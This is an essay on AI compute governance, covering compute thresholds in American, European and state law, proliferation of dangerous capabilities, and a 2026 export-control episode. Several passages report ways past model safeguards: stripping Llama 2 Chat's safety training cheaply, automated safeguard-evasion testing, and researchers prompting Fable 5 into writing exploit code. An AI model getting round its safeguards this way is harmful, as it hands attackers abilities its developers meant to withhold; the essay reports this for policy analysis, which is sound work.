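Oversight of this kind can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", if those risks come from the most capable models. Both qualifications matter because a dangerous capability remains just as dangerous after a more advanced one appears, and once it is cheap enough to obtain, monitoring the largest investors no longer reveals who has it.

Before that happens, the leading developers can warn governments. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of their paper, Heim and Pilz call the time between the discovery of a capability and its spread the "critical period". They want developers to tell governments what they have found and what might happen when others find it. If the developers test for the right things and report the results honestly, everyone else can learn what to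 prepare for. Overseeing a few companies can therefore also help protect against people the oversight doesn't cover.

Governments can also prepare by controlling things other than AI. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, for example, a government can restrict laboratory equipment and have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. It can also pay leading developers to build defences with their better models. Pilz and colleagues expect these defences to work best against individuals, whose models will be far behind, and less well against an authoritarian state that can train something close to the frontier. The defences could also be intrusive. A system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages, and one that protects a sensitive network might need permission to act on it without waiting for a human.

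Sometimes these measures will not be enough. Biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, and a model that nobody can control cannot be used for defence. A careful developer could refuse to deploy such a model, but the access effect would eventually let a less careful developer build a similar one. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to restrict the most dangerous capabilities before they appear. These could include moratoria on particular kinds of research and, in Heim and Pilz's summary, tighter control of access to compute.

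The division was never absolute. Compute controls also have a role in managing proliferation when defence looks hopeless, although they can at most delay the spread. A pause in development could also only delay it, and Pilz and colleagues think a pause is likely to work only while few developers have the capability. A longer pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and might still fail.

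The plan also depends on recognising in time which capabilities favour attackers. Pilz and colleagues admit that this is hard to predict, which is why they want the emergency measures ready in advance. But the capability may spread while a government waits for good evidence, and acting early will sometimes restrict harmless research. Pilz and colleagues do not say how much evidence a government should have before it acts.

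### What remains outside

In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues, with Heim again among the lead authors, explained the division in terms of compute quantities. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls over time, while the compute needed for a frontier model rises. How far efficiency gains undermine compute governance therefore depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching some fixed level of capability. They thought this analysis would change if scaling stopped improving capabilities or if developers learned to train large models on scattered hardware.

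Their list of limits also includes changes that people make after training. Meta spent a good deal on safety testing for Llama 2 Chat, which it released for download. Researchers with $200 and a single graphics processor then removed the model's safety training, and it answered most harmful requests. No rule about large clusters would have caught their work.

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, which is also scarce, physical and hard to produce, and they find the record of nuclear controls encouraging. The comparison fails once a model's weights are released, because anyone who downloads them already has the product of the computing, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to act before such models are widely available.

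Their recommendation to exempt small-scale computing makes the proliferation problem larger. They accept that many capabilities, including risky ones, will then become achievable on "ungovernable" compute, and they propose using governable compute in the meantime to develop defences.

The paper ends with eight research directions, the first of which concerns this division. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may determine *when* a capability becomes available, to whom and for what purpose, but not *whether* it does. They ask how far this is correct and what would make society more resilient if it is. They also ask whether the compute needed for a capability could help predict if it will favour attackers or defenders, and whether defenders could win by running their systems on a larger scale.

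The other seven directions are mostly about making oversight work:

- **Verification:** How can an inspector check what chips a country has, and what it uses them for, without learning its secrets?
- **Regulatory flight:** Which rules would drive AI work to countries with weaker ones, and how could governments find black-market chips there?
- **Other countries:** How will states caught between the great powers respond to competition over chips?
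- **Cloud providers:** Should a provider be partly liable if it makes little effort to prevent misuse?
- **Limits of scaling:** How long can spending grow? On the trends of the time, one leading system would cost 2.2 per cent of American GDP in 2032, about as much as a year of the Apollo programme.
- **Pilots:** Which measures can governments test first, as the United States and the Soviet Union tested the seismic detection of nuclear explosions in 1988?
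- **Privacy:** How much privacy must people give up for security, and can better technology reduce the loss?

The imbalance makes sense in a paper about compute, but it left proliferation management, the harder problem, with a much less developed research programme. Someone who accepted the whole argument would know a good deal about what to ask Nvidia or Amazon, but little about what to do in the year after a dangerous capability became cheap.

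### Five ways past the frontier

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) tried to fill this gap. It began as a Cambridge master's dissertation in July 2024 and appeared online that December. Kembery argues that existing policy belongs to a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which dangerous models are expensive, conspicuous and few. Kembery also describes a "Proliferation" paradigm with five pathways, abbreviated as SHADOW ("open-weight" supplies both the O and the W).

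| Pathway | How it works | Kembery's evidence | Problem for compute governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | Better data and algorithms reduce the size a model needs | Microsoft's Phi models matched rivals about twice their size | Training falls below the compute thresholds |
| Hidden models | Developers stay below a reporting rule, ignore it or work abroad | OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a public leaderboard under another name | Regulators do not know that the model exists |
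| Augmented models | Users improve a finished model with prompts, tools or a little extra training | Some methods equal 5 to 20 times more training compute, for under 1 per cent of the cost | A model can become dangerous after its assessment |
| Decentralised processes | Developers rent scattered chips or divide a model between sites | Akash, a marketplace for computing, offered 85 Nvidia A100 chips | There is no single data centre to inspect |
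| Open-weight models | Anyone can download the finished model | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 350,000 | Users skip the expensive training, and nobody can recall the copies |

The evidence for the five pathways is uneven. Open-weight models were already common in 2024, and people were already augmenting them. Decentralised training was hardly a threat, since a mid-sized company such as Stability AI might have had 5,400 A100s, compared with Akash's 85. Kembery acknowledges this and concedes that hidden models are not really a technological pathway, but a result of applying a reporting rule to the other four.

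The pathways are more worrying when combined. Someone could download an open-weight model, improve it with a method found online and rent the chips anonymously. Kembery thinks "frontier" is a poor metaphor here and prefers a high-water mark, with all the older models still below the surface. A regulator who looks only at the newest model may miss an old one that somebody has just made more capable.

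Kembery keeps the division between the frontier and everything else, and still expects compute governance to be important for large models, but disagrees with Sastry and colleagues about small amounts of compute. Kembery argues that small models make regulating compute more important, and suggests that marketplaces like Akash let people rent a limited amount anonymously but require them to identify themselves or explain their purpose if they want more. This would bring some of the exempted compute back under oversight.

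It would also bring back the objections to such oversight. Customers who value privacy, many of whom have nothing to hide, could move to another marketplace. Kembery accepts that the rules should depend on evidence of real danger, and that if the marketplaces add no real risk, as may have been true in 2024, governments should leave them alone. To find out whether they add risk, researchers would have to learn who uses these services, what for, and whether anonymity or just low prices attract them.

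Kembery's other proposals concern algorithms and information. Developers could let researchers study a model without handing over its weights, and people who discover a way to remove a model's safeguards could be more careful about publishing it. Kembery thinks that if dangerous capabilities ever need only a smartphone's compute, regulating nearly every device would be impossible and controlling information might become critical. The American government's experience with RSA encryption suggests that such control would be difficult.

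## Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether an old model matters depends on what a government is trying to prevent. Helen Toner divided the problem on this basis in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a nonproliferation strategy to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

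A frontier target is a policy aim that concerns the most advanced AI systems at any given time. A government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI has a frontier target, and it can ignore last year's models. A fixed-capability target concerns a specific level of ability, however cheap that ability becomes. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. For these aims, older models matter as much as they did when they were new, and so do cheaper models with the same ability.

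Toner does not number the steps of the argument for separating the two, but it comes to this:

1. Some policy aims concern whatever AI is most advanced, and others concern one level of ability.
2. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls over time.
3. Compute controls can single out only large users of compute at a tolerable cost in intrusion.

Therefore compute oversight suits frontier targets, and over time it fails for fixed-capability targets.

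Under this conclusion, compute controls can still delay the spread of a capability. Toner favours some delay because it lengthens the "adaptation buffer", the time society has to prepare. Toner applies the argument only to people misusing AI, not to AI systems escaping human control.

### How strong are the premises?

Frontier oversight and proliferation management are easy to confuse because the same rule can serve either aim. In an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Helen Toner defended compute thresholds as a way to pick out the newest models. Her reason was that nobody yet knows what those models can do, not that every model above 10^26 FLOP is dangerous.

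A threshold for that purpose has to rise as the frontier advances, while a threshold meant to catch models with one dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute. Suppose both start at 10^26 FLOP, the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute for a given ability by a factor of 3 a year. After three years, the first threshold should be 1.25×10^28 FLOP and the second 3.7×10^24, a difference of more than 3,000 times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses moving a threshold up with the frontier, but adds that governments might have to keep one below the frontier if society adapts too slowly.

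The evidence for the second premise is good, though researchers disagree widely about the rate. But the cost falls because people keep doing research, and a government could try to stop them. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. One suggestion is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Rationing researchers' compute looks less promising, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

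The third premise combines a value judgement with the fact that large users are few and conspicuous. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, renting enough chips for 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, so a rule at that level affected no individual, university laboratory or start-up. Inspectors could also recognise a cluster that large without looking closely at what it was running. Both advantages fade at lower levels of compute, and monitoring ordinary computing can expose almost any part of a person's life. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls government oversight of ever-smaller developers "both difficult and undesirable".

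How undesirable it is depends on the alternative. Someone who expects an unmonitored model to kill millions of people may accept inspections that others would find outrageous. This is the easiest of the three premises for a reasonable person to reject.

### Ever less uranium

Advocates of nonproliferation are encouraged by the limited spread of nuclear weapons, which no more than about a dozen countries have acquired. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that this took measures including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The controls were at least partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

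Toner imagines a world in which nuclear technology improves the way AI does, so that a small bomb takes less uranium every year and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first the authorities can monitor large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants, much as they do now, but later they have to monitor smaller stocks and simpler equipment. Soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually anyone with enough land could make a bomb. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Toner describes international inspectors visiting a farmhouse because its owner has a couple of acres.

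The regime becomes both more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors watching ten enrichment plants can station someone at each. With a million farms, they will spend nearly all their time on innocent people, and they will miss ten thousand farms if they overlook one in a hundred.

The same thing happens with chips. The table starts from a capability that today requires a month-long training run on 100,000 H100s. It shows how many H100s would be enough in later years, at two rates of algorithmic progress from the range of published estimates. Better chips would reduce the numbers further.

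| Years from now | Compute falls 3 times a year | Compute falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 6 | 140 | Less than 1 |
| 8 | 15 | Less than 1 |

A regulator that starts with a handful of companies would have to add smaller cloud providers, then universities and start-ups, and finally people with a few chips at home. This assumes that everyone has to train the model from scratch. Someone who can download it needs only enough chips to run it.

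Barnett's plan for halting AI development shows how the widening might happen. Governments would ban training above a threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. As algorithms improved, they would have to lower the training threshold and then the size limit for unmonitored clusters. If developers learned to spread a training run over many small clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett accepts that compute governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

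Barnett and Toner therefore largely agree about where unchecked progress leads. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare to stop that progress, while Toner concludes that they should prepare for the capability to spread. Gundlach and colleagues' Meek Models paper likewise expects that limiting total compute might not be enough, and that governments would have to monitor far more systems or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or new research.

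Toner's analogy applies to a capability only if its cost keeps falling far enough for it to end up in the farmhouse, and if the authorities care about the same level of capability throughout, as they do with the small bomb. The second condition fails when the danger lies in having a better weapon than someone else.

### A test for the hard cases

A mathematical test helps to tell the two kinds of target apart. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel to the Meek Models paper, ask whether a developer with a small, constant budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially. Let P(C) be performance with effective compute C. If the leader's effective compute multiplies by b every year and the small developer's by a lower factor, a, the gap after t years is:

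gap = P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

If performance has a maximum, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the same limit. If performance has no maximum and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C). This function grows extremely slowly. With base-10 logarithms, it rises only from 1 to 2 as C rises from 10^10 to 10^100. The leader therefore keeps an advantage on most measures without a maximum.

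The same skill can involve either kind of target, as chess shows. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the ability to beat humans is widely available. But more compute still helps chess programs beat one another. A policy about beating humans would have a fixed-capability target, while a policy about having the best program would have a frontier target. To classify a danger, we therefore have to ask whether the harm depends on reaching a certain level of capability or on being ahead of others.

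Helping a novice make a pathogen is a fixed-capability target. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner distinguished a novice making a known pathogen from an expert making a new and more sophisticated one. The novice needs reliable help with a task that people already know how to do. Once a model can provide that help, a better model adds little to the danger. Frontier oversight covers this ability when it first appears, because only the leading developers have it then, but it is a fixed-capability target even at that stage.

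The expert's case is less clear, because there may be no obvious limit to how dangerous a new pathogen could be. But experts may rely on specialised biological design tools, some of which take far less compute than a large language model. Such a tool might be dangerous without ever being at the compute frontier, so overseeing the largest training runs could miss it from the start.

Toner also treats attacks on a power grid as a fixed-capability target. This is right while the grid's defences stay the same, since an attacker needs only enough capability to get past them. Unlike smallpox, however, a power grid can be repaired and updated. If its operators kept improving their defences with the latest models, an attacker would also need a model close to the frontier, and the grid would start to become a frontier target.

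That would require operators to move quickly. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A utility that takes two years to replace its software faces a fixed-capability problem, regardless of what the leading models can do.

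A rival state's military edge is a frontier target because it depends on how the rival's capabilities compare with those of other states. Toner gives the example of battlefield decisions, where the side that observes and acts faster has a large advantage. This is why Toner thinks export controls on chips can make sense. They could reduce the number of countries and companies able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, though they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight in a basement.

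Particular military abilities can still be fixed-capability targets. If software only has to recognise a tank in a satellite photograph, a rival with fewer chips will develop it a little later. Fogelson and colleagues expect compute controls to maintain a lasting gap where better performance always matters, and only to delay a rival elsewhere. Military advantage as a whole could become a fixed-capability target if most of the abilities that matter in war turned out to have a ceiling.

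Automated AI research is the hardest of the five cases to classify, but at present it looks like a frontier target. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that today's open-weight models are not capable enough to improve themselves repeatedly, and that smaller laboratories lack the compute for the necessary research and training. Its author works for a company that serves open-weight models. If the fear is that one company will use automated research to pull far ahead of everyone else, the leading companies are the right ones to watch.

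However, the ability to do a researcher's job is also a fixed level of capability. Because a finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, someone who obtained an automated researcher could make progress on algorithms without another large training run. Experiments would still take compute, but the finding that only very tight caps would slow such research much suggests that a modest amount is enough for substantial progress. So automated research probably changes from a frontier target to a fixed-capability target once these models spread. It would also strengthen the second premise by lowering the cost of every other capability faster.

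The fifth case is misuse that requires many copies of a model at once, such as a fraud in which the copies hold separate conversations with ten million people. Holding one such conversation is a fixed capability and may already take little compute. But the damage grows with the number of people the fraudster can reach, which depends on their compute.

### When misuse takes a lot of compute

That last case supports an objection to the third premise. Even if everyone has a capability, using it on a large scale still takes a large amount of compute, which governments can oversee. This is why Pilz and colleagues want cloud companies to develop ways to shut down a harmful model quickly.

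The objection is correct for misuse that needs scale, so the argument for separation should not rest on the claim that every capability that needs little compute is beyond the reach of compute controls. But a person who wants a model's help with one pathogen needs only one copy, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls cannot reliably reach the hardware for a few copies of a small model.

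Large-scale misuse also needs less compute over time. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, and estimated that more efficient algorithms alone reduce it by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a fraud that occupies 10,000 chips today will need about 120 in four years and 14 in six. Unless defences improve so that the fraudster has to reach many more people, this case will slowly come to resemble the novice with the pathogen.

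Overseeing use is also more intrusive than overseeing training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies should report customers who use far more compute to run a model than its developer used to train it. It concedes that the companies would have to learn something about what their customers were doing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs.

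Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial operation. But none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. People who run open-weight models on their own machines also avoid the cloud companies.

Another difficulty is that running a model for longer can make it more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers someone using 100,000 times the usual compute on a few important tasks, which might raise a model below a threshold to the level of one above it. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the enhanced answer costs $1,000. A bill of that size would not stand out among a cloud company's customers. Older models may not be able to make good use of so much compute, but developers are quickly finding ways to use more.

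### Can the strongest models protect everyone else?

Another objection is that the leaders' models could defend everyone against weaker ones, a possibility Heim raised in 2023. For example, a newer Claude might develop vaccines against viruses that someone designed with an older one. If this worked reliably, a government would only have to keep the defenders ahead, and the novice and the power grid would become frontier targets.

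The case for giving defenders access to advanced AI is strongest in computer security. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more chips. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can use AI to find and fix its flaws before releasing it. Saxe wants companies to make their best cyber capabilities widely available, with monitoring, so that defenders can use them.

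Toner replies that this kind of defence can work to some extent in some cases, but sees it as a way to prepare for a capability's spread, not a reason to prevent the spread. Even the best model helps defenders only once they use it, and in the Cognitive Revolution interview Toner expected a teenager in a basement to start using a newly released model long before thousands of infrastructure companies had reviewed their old code. Toner would therefore put more effort into simple defensive tools that water treatment plant operators can install without knowing much about AI.

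Toner's reply is convincing for infrastructure, where having a better model is very different from using it. It is less convincing for a large software company that can check its own code with a frontier model before anyone else has access to the model. Saxe's argument does not apply as easily to biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. After designing a vaccine, people also still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

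In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested to Toner that perhaps no adaptation against engineered pandemics is good enough, which would leave preventing the spread of the models as the only option. Toner answered that the models would spread anyway. Her answer depends on the second and third premises, but not on the defences working. Someone who still wants to stop the spread would have to show that governments can keep the cost from falling, or that people should accept much more intrusive controls.

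## Where law and policy draw the line

A law about frontier models has to define them. Legislators have mostly used a threshold of training compute, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue. In 2026 the American government instead began to act on the capabilities of particular models. Researchers have also proposed a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run. Each test covers a different set of models, and the sets overlap less as algorithms improve.

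### The thresholds in law

President Biden set the first prominent threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Anyone using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order also covered hardware. According to Ansari, its reporting rules applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s. Because the rules applied to hardware, the government could have known about a cluster before anyone had used it to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

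The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the other criteria the Commission may use, including the model's size, energy use, test results and number of users, with 10,000 registered business users as one benchmark. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that pose such risk but don't meet the numerical criteria.

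The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold for a frontier model as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training toward it. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

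New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had passed a version that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but later amendments brought the act close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
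| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, plus models the Commission designates | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

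The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that bipartisan draft legislation in Congress would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

A developer that trains a model with 5×10^25 operations has duties in Europe but not under California's law. Britain has no statutory threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. None of these rules counts the compute used to run a model after training.

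### How a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 3 each year. Two years later it takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

About five weeks later, the training compute needed for the capability also falls below the European threshold. If it fell 10 times a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all training, the capability would need 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two. Although the law has not changed, it no longer covers a newly trained model with the capability that worried lawmakers.

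At the same time, more and more models exceed the threshold. No known model had used 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order, and Grok 4 used about five times that amount less than two years later. Reaching a threshold also gets cheaper. At the prices used earlier for H100s, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, and if chips keep improving at their usual rate, the same run will cost about $7 million in two years. A threshold that originally applied to a few very rich companies will then apply to much smaller ones, whose models may be far behind the frontier.

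Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90 per cent confidence in each range. They expect each year to add more models than the year before. A regulator that can examine fifteen models carefully would probably have to review most of the others only on paper.

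One answer is for the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, as Erben and colleagues recommend in work cited by Ansari. On Kumar and Manning's figures, this would roughly halve the number of models covered in 2028. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so, and companies that would gain or lose from any change are likely to argue over it.

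A relative threshold avoids that argument because it moves automatically. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is only 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, a number an agency could plan for.

This threshold is hard to set because someone has to know the size of the largest run. If it is Grok 4's, at 5×10^26, the threshold should now be 5×10^25. If a company has secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold should be 5×10^26, and most of the models on a regulator's list should not be there. A developer planning a run also needs to know whether the rules will apply, and a rival's larger run could change the answer while its own is in progress. A government could give developers that certainty by publishing one threshold each year, but identifying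 the largest run requires good reporting from every leading developer, including those abroad.

A relative threshold also stops covering capabilities while they are still dangerous. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a new run as large as today's record will no longer be within a factor of ten of the largest in about 17 months. That suits a rule aimed at the frontier, but a static threshold is better for a rule aimed at a fixed capability.

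A threshold set in dollars corresponds to more compute as chips get cheaper. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million. That sum buys about 7×10^25 operations at the same H100 prices, and would buy nearly 3×10^26 after four more years of cheaper chips. Frontier training compute has grown faster than this because leading developers have also increased their budgets.

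### Counting the developer's money

A revenue test is easy to apply because companies already keep accounts. It also spares firms that could not afford to comply. Similarly, American banking law subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advised against general tests of a developer's size. The governor had asked for their study after vetoing SB 1047, and they finished it in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. They argued that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had just done, and that a very large company in another industry may only be trying AI out.

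SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so the law does not cover a supermarket chain with a chatbot, however much the chain sells. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale has almost no revenue, so it could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties.

A test based on spending would catch that laboratory, as well as a company that spreads its budget over many training runs, each too small to produce a model that counts as frontier. But spending on AI is harder to audit than revenue. Google, for example, uses the same chips for research, search and customers' work, so someone would have to decide how much of the chips' cost to count.

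Neither test helps once a capability has spread, because a person who downloads a model and modifies it at home may have no AI revenue and hardly any costs.

### The dispute over a first filter

The debate is about whether training compute is a good enough measure to decide which models deserve a closer look. Almost nobody involved thinks it measures danger well.

Heim and Koessler made the case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* in 2024. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, so a government can impose duties before the model exists. The figure is easy to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. It also tracks what the developer can afford. Heim and Koessler wanted governments to use the threshold only to identify models that need a closer look, and then to test those models to decide what precautions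 they need.

Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known objection, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in the same year. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments were overestimating anyone's ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. One example was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. Hooker suggested that any threshold should at least move over time and form part of an index with other measures of risk.

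Hooker's example is well below any legal threshold, so it does not show that a threshold would misclassify the most capable models. DeepSeek's R1 is a better test. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California, named it as one of the frontier models of March 2025. The same approximation puts the training of R1's base model at about 3×10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, so both would have missed it.

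Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error for a filter, because nobody then tests the model or learns that the filter has failed. When the filter wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer only pays for some unnecessary tests. The case for using compute as the filter is therefore good for finding whoever spends the most on it, but considerably weaker for finding everyone close behind.

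*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) goes further and argues that compute thresholds have distorted American security policy. A threshold at 10^26 would not affect two of its examples. The first is the Ukrainian armed forces' use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, one of Nvidia's high-end chips. The second is a data set of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

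The examples are good evidence against using compute to measure military danger in general. They are weaker evidence against a rule about frontier models, because such a rule was never likely to control a fixed and fairly modest ability like recognising a vehicle or a radar.

Gupta and Reddie's political argument seems stronger. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that would have controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of some models, selected largely by their training compute. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy. Nobody had to show that the dangers had gone away, because the framework had never specified them precisely. Gupta and Reddie want governments to define the harmful ability first, then use regularly updated tests to see which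 systems have it.

Bommasani and colleagues took a position between these two. They thought compute might work best as an easy first screen but should not be used alone, and they recommended choosing each threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. Regulators could, for example, test for the relevant ability if the aim is to prevent misuse, or count users if it is to prevent widespread disruption. The choice also depends on when the quantity becomes known, how easily people can agree on a measurement, and whether an outsider can check it.

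The last question matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a rule does not cover them. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York that may have had little effect because they left this decision to the regulated organisations. Compute does fairly well on this question if cloud providers cooperate. Test results can do better, since an outsider with access to the model can repeat the tests. But test results are available only after training, and user counts only after release, so both come too late to trigger duties about how to train the model.

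### What testing costs and can miss

Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. A rule that covers every model able to break into a certain kind of network applies whether training took 10^26 operations or 10^23. Some consumer-safety law already works this way. American regulators limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million by testing the products, regardless of the kind of factory that made them.

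The ability to attack a computer system is harder to measure than lead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes tests in which the company's new model looked for flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that the model was below "Critical", a capability threshold in the company's safety policy, but warned that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

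A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. A model that breaks into the browser has the ability to do so, but one that fails might still succeed with a more skilful user and better tools.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards. Even at the chips' full speed, that comes to about 8×10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of a 10^26 training run. Expert staff and time are probably scarcer than computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved people from other teams in the month before that model's release to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. A government that wants to repeat this work needs people with the same skills for every model that might be over the threshold.

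### What triggered the American restrictions of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order defines a "covered frontier model" by its performance and does not mention training compute. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to qualify as covered.

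Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, to impose a binding restriction. It barred every foreign national from using two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few organisations working on cyber defence. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it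 switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the restriction the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The department's letter gave no details of its concern, but officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The model's capability was part of the reason for acting, but it was not enough by itself. The government had let the release go ahead and stepped in when it heard that the safeguards might not work.

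Anthropic later tried to reproduce the findings with other models. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if the result is right, the government blocked a leading model for something many older models could also do, and a threshold set at that ability would have covered half the industry.

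Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The filter also caused more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

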